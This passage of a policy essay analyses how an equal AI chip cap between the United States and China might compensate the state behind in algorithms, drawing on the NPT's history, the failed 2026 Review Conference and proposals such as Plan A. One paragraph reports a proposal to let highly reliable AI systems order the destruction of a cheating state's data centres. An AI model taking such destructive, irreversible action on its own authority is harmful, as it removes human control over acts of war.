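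China's refusal can't have been a complaint about its own legal rank. In the 1960s it had only a handful of weapons, was far behind both superpowers, and distrusted rules they had written together. Its experience fits the Indian pattern of rejecting limits while catching up and accepting them afterwards. This is weak evidence for the present, because by 1992 China had also opened its economy, the Soviet Union had collapsed and France was joining too. But a Chinese government that expects to close the gap in AI within a few years could follow the same course.

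### What the lower rank gave up in 1995

The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which Article X required its members to meet and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. That vote gave the states without nuclear weapons their best leverage, because they were the majority and could have asked for progress on disarmament before each renewal.

On 11 May 1995 they agreed to make the treaty permanent. In return, according to the popular history site America's Best History, the conference strengthened the reviews that members hold every five years and set goals that included a ban on nuclear tests. It also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The scientist Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that other countries were pressing American officials about when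 the United States would stop testing.

The nuclear states delivered only part of what they promised when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. Countries signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. Singh argues that the extension legitimised five countries' arsenals for ever and left India no choice but to arm openly. That overstates the legal effect, since Article VI still requires those five countries to pursue disarmament negotiations, and India had already tested a device in 1974. But he is right that the states without nuclear weapons lost their ability to let the treaty lapse.

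Many states without nuclear weapons nevertheless wanted a permanent treaty, because an expiry date would also have put their neighbours' restraint in doubt. A follower under a chip cap, by contrast, would have one main rival, so an expiry date would give it bargaining power without the risk of an arms race among its neighbours.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The bargain was under heavy strain by May 2026, when the members' five-yearly review failed for the third time in a row. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and fourth drafts of the final document. By the fourth, negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the modernisation of arsenals and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. They had also dropped the principle that a permanent treaty does not entitle the nuclear states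 to keep their weapons forever.

Even this weaker text failed, over a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran's representative replied that two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Israel, had attacked Iran twice in less than eight months. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, finds that each of the three recent failures came from a single regional dispute, and argues that such conferences should not focus on these disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also gives Iran as the main cause, but suggests that something else might have broken the talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five nuclear states for the lack of new commitments.

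The drafts support the association's criticism. The states without nuclear weapons had lost most of their stronger demands before the dispute over Iran ended the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the nuclear states afterwards that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear states did not keep theirs.

 

Six months after the 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026). The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Yet the treaty remains in force with 191 members. Most of them evidently still prefer an unequal treaty to none, even though the nuclear states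 have not disarmed.

### How far the comparison holds

The NPT is legally unequal, whereas an equal chip cap would give both states the same allowance. That should make a cap less humiliating, but the Soviet Union's reaction in 1946 suggests that a common rule will not satisfy a rival that sees a real disadvantage behind it. Legal inequality also helped the lower-ranked states in one way. Because the NPT openly favours five states, its negotiators had to write down what those states owed in return, and other members have cited Article VI against them ever since. Under an equal cap, the state with worse algorithms would have no such text to cite unless it negotiated one.

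A lead in algorithms can shrink, whereas a country's legal rank under the NPT stays the same however much progress it makes. In the earlier constant-speed example, equal chips cut the leader's advantage from six months to 2.8 months, or to zero if the two sides' researchers are equally good. But the lead can also grow, particularly once AI systems do most of the research, and the follower would then have no legal protection against falling further behind.

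The larger difference is that most states in the lower rank were not racing the nuclear powers. Mexico or Sweden could accept the American arsenal because it would have existed anyway, and because the treaty restrained countries closer to home. China competes directly with the United States, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946 or India in 1968, both of which refused a lower rank. West Germany and Japan accepted it despite facing nuclear rivals, but they had American protection, and no country can offer China similar protection against the United States.

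A state that is behind may also stay at a disadvantage for longer in AI than in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after a first strike, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A state that is behind in AI therefore can't be sure that any fixed level of capability will be enough, whereas a smaller nuclear power can feel safe without matching the largest arsenal.

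Civil technology is also harder to offer under a chip cap. The NPT bans a weapon and leaves members free to build power stations under inspection. A chip cap limits the hardware for both military and civilian AI, so a promise of peaceful use would not restore the civilian computing that states lose.

States outside the two leading powers would be much closer to the NPT's lower rank. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If those two agreed on equal caps, they would probably want limits on everyone else, because either could otherwise move its chips or researchers to a third country. Smaller allowances for the rest would make the existing inequality a legal one. If the two powers based those allowances on how many chips each country held on a certain date, as the NPT based rank on nuclear tests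 before a cutoff date, other governments would have a reason to buy as many chips as they could before then.

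## What could the follower be given, and would the leader agree?

An equal chip cap does not compensate the state with worse algorithms for its disadvantage, so that state would have to bargain for any compensation. It could ask for extra chips, the leader's algorithms, limits on research or on what AI systems may do, or money. The leader would care most about which of these concessions it could take back if the agreement failed.

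### More chips for the follower

In the six-month example, the follower would match the leader's effective compute if it had 1.7 times as many chips as the leader. Inspectors could check an unequal cap as easily as an equal one, since only the permitted number changes.

Agreeing on that number would be hard. Published rates of progress imply that a six-month lead in methods is worth anywhere from 1.3 to 7.7 times as many chips. If the leader held 100,000 chips, it could defend offering the follower 130,000, and the follower could defend demanding 770,000. The leader would gain by playing down its methods and the follower by admitting how bad its own are, though both usually boast about them. Each state could train a model on identical hardware as a test, but the leader would have reason to hold back its best methods, and a small test would miss any that work only at large scale.

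It is uncertain whether the United States or China should get the extra chips. If China already gets more from each unit of compute, as the earlier calculation suggests for most inputs, the chips should go to the United States, but Washington would have to argue that American methods are worse in order to claim them.

A ratio of 1.7 also would not keep the two sides level for long. In the constant-speed example, the leader's researchers are about 1.6 times as productive as the follower's with the same chips. Since the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the follower would need 2.5 times the leader's chips to match its pace of research. With 1.7 times, it would still end up about 1.3 months behind.

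The leader could rent the extra chips to the follower from its own data centres instead of selling them, so that the follower wouldn't keep them after the leader's advantage in algorithms had gone. But the leader could then also switch them off in a crisis, so the follower would depend on its rival for its compensation.

### Sharing the methods

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, relies on companies sharing their research under a rule of "total research transparency". A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains the rule on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone could see whatever a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret. Companies could keep inventing methods but would have to publish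 them, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use.

Sharing algorithms has a great advantage over a chip ratio, because nobody has to measure the gap first. The leader gives away whatever edge it has, whether that is 1.7-fold or, if it was wrong about being ahead, nothing. The follower would not catch up at once, though, because large collections of training tasks and software tuned to particular chips are hard to copy from a description.

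Plan A also changes each country's share of the world's compute. Forethought puts the shares before the deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. By 2040 they would be 35%, 20% and 45%. Total compute would grow about 10,000-fold by then, so the United States' share would fall without it having to give up any chips. If the United States and China then used the same methods, the United States would still have 1.75 times China's effective compute. That is about the same advantage as in the six-month example, but it would come from hardware.

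Checking compliance would be simple for declared projects, since outsiders could look at the research directly. Outsiders have less access today. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to connect each question to a specific risk in advance, and companies could redact what they had shared. Secret projects would still publish nothing, and a leader could reveal its second-best methods while using better ones in private.

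Once the follower has learned a method, the leader can't take it back. Forethought points out that China would keep the algorithms, and most likely the best chip technology, even if both countries destroyed each other's data centres.

The leader would give up less under more limited sharing. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two governments use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The METR author expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors instead of full transparency. Audits could reassure the follower that the leader was obeying the rules, but they would be very little compensation because they would not teach the follower to train better models.

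### Limits on research

An agreement can also stop the leader from adding to its advantage, as the research restrictions in MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty would. The leader would still keep its existing edge under the draft's common training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators could offset that edge by limiting the leader to about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but they would then have the same argument over the ratio.

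The effect of a research ban depends on whether it also forbids copying. Suppose neither state does new research, but the follower may adopt the leader's existing methods. If diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap each month, as in the constant-speed example, the gap halves in about five months and shrinks by about 80% in a year. If the ban also forbids adopting those methods, the gap stays the size it was at signing. A follower should therefore ask for a list of methods that both sides may see and use.

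In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic proposes giving advanced knowledge only to researchers with security clearances, and having Chinese officials and researchers work permanently in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. This would share methods between the two governments and keep them from everyone else. Another commenter replies that if someone then found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments could secretly run it, so the agreement would hold only if each was too afraid of its own AI to do so.

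A research ban keeps the leader from using its best asset only while the ban lasts, because its researchers keep their skills and could start again the day after it ended. The follower's protection therefore depends on the monitoring, which relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman considers China much better suited to building infrastructure than to independent auditing or truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. An American government might conclude that only American researchers would stop work.

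### A ceiling on capabilities

A limit on what AI systems can do would account for differences in methods directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, both countries under Plan A would raise a shared ceiling at the same time and rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. The leader would have to wait whenever it reached the ceiling. By Gan's figures, the ceiling would have to stay fixed for about 12 months for a follower six months behind to catch up with a leader that had stopped there. With a six-month lead, the leader could still use its efficiency to run about 1.8 times as many copies of the permitted model.

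Much therefore depends on who decides when to raise the ceiling. The leader would want to raise it as soon as its next model was ready. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for such decisions. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping accepts the ban. This example should worry a follower, because the banned advance was made by the follower's own company.

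One of Plan A's authors replied that even such a loose arrangement would be much better than the status quo, and invited better ideas. One possible rule would keep the ceiling fixed until both states reached it, with a time limit so that neither could delay indefinitely.

A leader may have reasons to wait even without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that compete for profit and share the risk of a disaster. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research supports and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Faster safety progress and greater danger make this outcome more likely. But there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so a follower cannot count on the leader to wait.

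### Models, income and guarantees in hardware

The follower could receive some of the benefits of AI instead of the means to build it. In the one-sided deal sketched in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, China might get older models or a share of the economic gains. Plan A would similarly offer countries other than the two leading powers data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the wealth those systems create. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a comparable promise about peaceful nuclear technology.

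The leader can withdraw online access to a model at any time, but it can't recall weights that the follower has downloaded. Online access would still let the follower distil the model, so the leader would share some capabilities even if it revealed no methods.

Money could make up for a loss of control only if the sums were enormous. In the earlier payoff example, where the danger in a race is 0.2, a deal that gives the follower 30% of control is worth 1.78 to it. A follower that expects to win 70% of control by racing values the race at 2.24. To change the follower's mind, the leader would have to pay it 0.46, nearly half of what the follower thinks survival is worth, or raise its share of control from 30% to about 43%. Since the leader could also stop paying, income better suits states that have no hope of winning the race.

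Some of the follower's fears concern what the leader might do later, and hardware could address these more directly. The special processors that Aarne and Petrie discuss could, in principle, block any work that took a state beyond its agreed share of compute. A limit built into the chips would not depend on the leader's good faith. But it would restrict only compute, so a state with a better algorithm could still produce a stronger model within its share.

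Plan A's chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending messages, so they would give the follower power over the leader's hardware as well. But the two states might not be equally vulnerable. The critique of Plan A suggests that China could gain by disabling everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less, and that American politicians would object for that reason. Friedman adds that placing data centres within the rival's reach could invite seizure, sabotage or a rushed attack after a false alarm. Forethought would consider letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction of a cheating state's data centres, because it doubts that human leaders would do so in time.

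### Review dates and a right of exit

A right to leave would limit how much the follower could lose if the gap grew. It is also realistic that a state would leave. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 12% in the first two years and 28% in the first five. Astral Codex Ten argues that any AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, citing New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026.

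The two sides would rank the remedies in nearly opposite orders because of this risk. If the agreement ended, the follower would keep the methods it had learned and any chips on its territory, but it would lose its income, its online access and the protection of a ceiling, which are the remedies the leader would prefer to offer.

| Remedy | What the follower gains | What the leader gives up | Can inspectors check it? | Can the leader take it back? |
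|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | More effective compute | Relative computing power | Yes, but not whether the ratio is fair | Only if it controls the chips |
| Shared methods | Higher efficiency | Its edge in methods | Yes for declared projects | No |
| Research limits | Time to catch up, if it may copy | New methods | With difficulty | Yes, by restarting research |
| Capability ceiling | Time to reach the same level | Use of stronger models | Only if tests detect hidden abilities | Yes, by leaving |
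| Access to models | Use of AI it cannot build | Sales and some secrecy | Yes | Online access yes, weights no |
| Income | Money | Money | Yes | Future payments only |
| Hardware guarantee | Protection against a breakout | Freedom to use its own chips | Only if both trust the device | Not without replacing or altering the chips |
| Reviews and exit | A limit on its losses | Certainty about the follower's restraint | Yes | Only at a review |

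Exchanging concessions in stages would narrow this disagreement. The leader could publish a quarter of its advantage every three months, for example, while the follower opened more of its data centres to inspection. If either side stopped, neither would have given everything away. Friedman similarly recommends narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions and withdrawal periods instead of a single grand bargain.

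The notice period would have to be longer than the leader's breakout time, which was about seven months in the earlier example. The cap and inspections would also have to stay in force until the notice period ended. Otherwise a state could break out legally by announcing its departure.

### Would Washington pay?

According to the METR author, the main obstacle to total transparency is that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

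Forethought fears that if the agreement collapsed, China would be better placed to win a new race, and it thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. It therefore wants versions of Plan A that preserve more of the current balance between the two countries.

Friedman argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up would make the agreement attractive to Beijing but unacceptable to Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification would not help, because it would not change how the agreement divided the benefits.

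Parts of this have good replies. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which is worth several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research and stay ahead, but the same comparison helps show how much of its lead it would lose by sharing its methods. At the earlier slope, having nine times the chips is worth about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and being 1.7 times as efficient is worth about 3.6. By that measure, the United States would give up about a fifth of its lead by sharing every method, and four fifths by accepting parity in chips.

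An equal cap would therefore be the larger concession for Washington. Parrack's version of slowing down could make it smaller, because it would limit only the compute that laboratories use for research and let them keep deploying AI on the rest. If the two countries capped only research compute equally, the United States would keep its other chips. Inspectors would then have to tell research from ordinary use, and the chips outside the cap would be available for a breakout.

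Plan A also presents what its critics fear as having some advantage. It favors more companies in more countries having frontier AI, partly to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. That reason answers the worry about an American monopoly better than it answers Forethought's worry about a Chinese victory.

Friedman's dilemma does not rule out an agreement. Under the earlier payoffs, both governments can prefer a deal to a race if they hold similar views of the danger and of who is winning. Friedman doubts that fear will lead them to similar views, because Chinese leaders may fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

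American politics is a further difficulty. Private companies own the methods and data centres, Congress controls the budget, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, so a president could not deliver alone what a negotiator had promised. A deal that visibly bound China might find more support. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) calls for the United States to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint if it slows down. Anthropic would first build a larger lead. It argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead in frontier capabilities, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But with a two-year lead, the United States would also have more to give up in any deal that China would accept as equal.

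### Pressure instead of payment

The leader could make refusal worse for the follower instead of offering a more generous deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 article about "trade throttling", Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

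In the payoff example, the follower that expected 70% of control from a race valued the race at 0.46 more than the deal. Either a payment of 0.46 or a credible threat of equal trade losses would persuade it to sign. Throttling that slowed its AI programme would also work if the follower then expected to win less than about 56% of control. If the threat succeeds, the leader loses almost nothing. If it fails, the leader must either carry it out and lose trade too, or lose credibility.

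The United States has considerable power of this kind over chips. Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But Washington has already restricted many chip sales and, since November, Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, so it can offer to lift those restrictions but can no longer threaten to impose them.

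Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American technology policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, with a middle path more likely than either. Using throttling to get an AI agreement would require some of both. The controls would have to be strict enough to hurt China, but China would have no reason to sign if they were permanent. If Washington lifted the controls in return for trade concessions, it would have less to offer in AI talks.

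The threat could also backfire. Friedman says the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security, so throttling would strengthen the case for making chips at home, and the threat would weaken as China's production grew. Throttling would also seem to confirm the suspicions of containment held by the Chinese experts Qi quoted.

Beijing would also have to consider that if the United States could use trade to obtain an agreement, it could do so again after China signed, to demand better terms. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Pressure might get China to negotiate, but the agreement would still need to limit further throttling while China complied. It would also still need to let China catch up in some way, since Goldstein and Salib start from the premise that China will not accept permanent second place.

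### A package in numbers

Suppose each state in the earlier breakout example has 100,000 chips. The leader could publish every method after a three-month delay. If the follower could adopt the methods immediately, its lag would fall from six months to three, and the efficiency gap would fall from a factor of 1.7 to 3^0.25, or about 1.3. A chip ratio of 1.3 to 1 in the follower's favour would offset the remaining gap. The table compares this package with others.

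| Package | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Remaining gap in methods | Leader's breakout time (months) | Follower's breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap, no compensation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 12 |
| More chips for the follower | 100,000 | 173,000 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Full sharing | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Delayed sharing, follower adds chips | 100,000 | 132,000 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
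| Delayed sharing, leader gives up chips | 76,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Full sharing under a lower equal cap | 76,000 | 76,000 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Leader gives up chips, no sharing | 58,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 | 12 | 12 |

Every package after the first gives the two states equal effective compute, but the packages are not equally safe. If the leader keeps all its chips, the follower gains the ability to break out in about seven months, and inspections that take eight months will be too slow to stop either state. The last three packages slow the leader down enough for the inspections to work.

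The packages also differ in how much they depend on the estimate of 1.7. Suppose the states choose delayed sharing and cut the leader to 76,000 chips. If methods improve tenfold a year, the leader still has about 1.35 times the follower's effective compute. If they improve 1.57-fold, the follower has about 1.17 times the leader's. Full sharing under a lower equal cap avoids such imbalances, provided both states can use the methods equally well, and neither state has to accept a smaller allowance than its rival. However, the leader has to give up about a quarter of its chips and share all its secret methods.

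None of the packages would keep the states equal if the leader's researchers remained better. In the constant-speed example, the leader's lead settled at 2.8 months under an equal cap. It would settle at about 2.1 months if the follower had 1.3 times the leader's chips, and at about one month if sharing also doubled the speed of diffusion. The sharing would therefore have to continue for as long as the cap did.
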